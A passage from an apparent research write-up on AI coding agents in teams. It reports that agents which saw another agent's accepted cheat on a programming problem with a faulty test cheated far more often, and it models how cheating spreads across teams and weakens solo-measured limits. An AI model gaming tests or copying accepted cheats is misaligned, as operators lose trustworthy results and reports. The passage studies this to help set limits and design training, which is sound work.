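Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. The share was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap largely disappeared. Warnings from honest agents helped much more before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied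 an accepted one.

A violation rate measured on agents working alone can therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a team. Suppose an operator allows cheating on 10% of tasks and measures 7% when agents work alone. If agents cheat 94% of the time when they can see an accepted cheat, the overall rate exceeds the limit once they see one on about 3.5% of tasks. Large teams can reach that point quickly. If 16 agents each cheat independently with probability 7%, each agent has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of its 15 teammates cheat. With the rates in the table, about 64% of agents would then cheat in the next round.

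Constrained training has the same weakness if its prompts contain only isolated tasks, because the average it constrains leaves out the situations in which agents cheat most. An operator who wants a limit to hold in teams needs to include training and test prompts in which other agents' violations have been accepted. Vaid's experiments don't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use, since most began with a planted cheat and all used programming problems with a faulty test.

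Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a cheating rate of at most about 3.5% on similar tasks.
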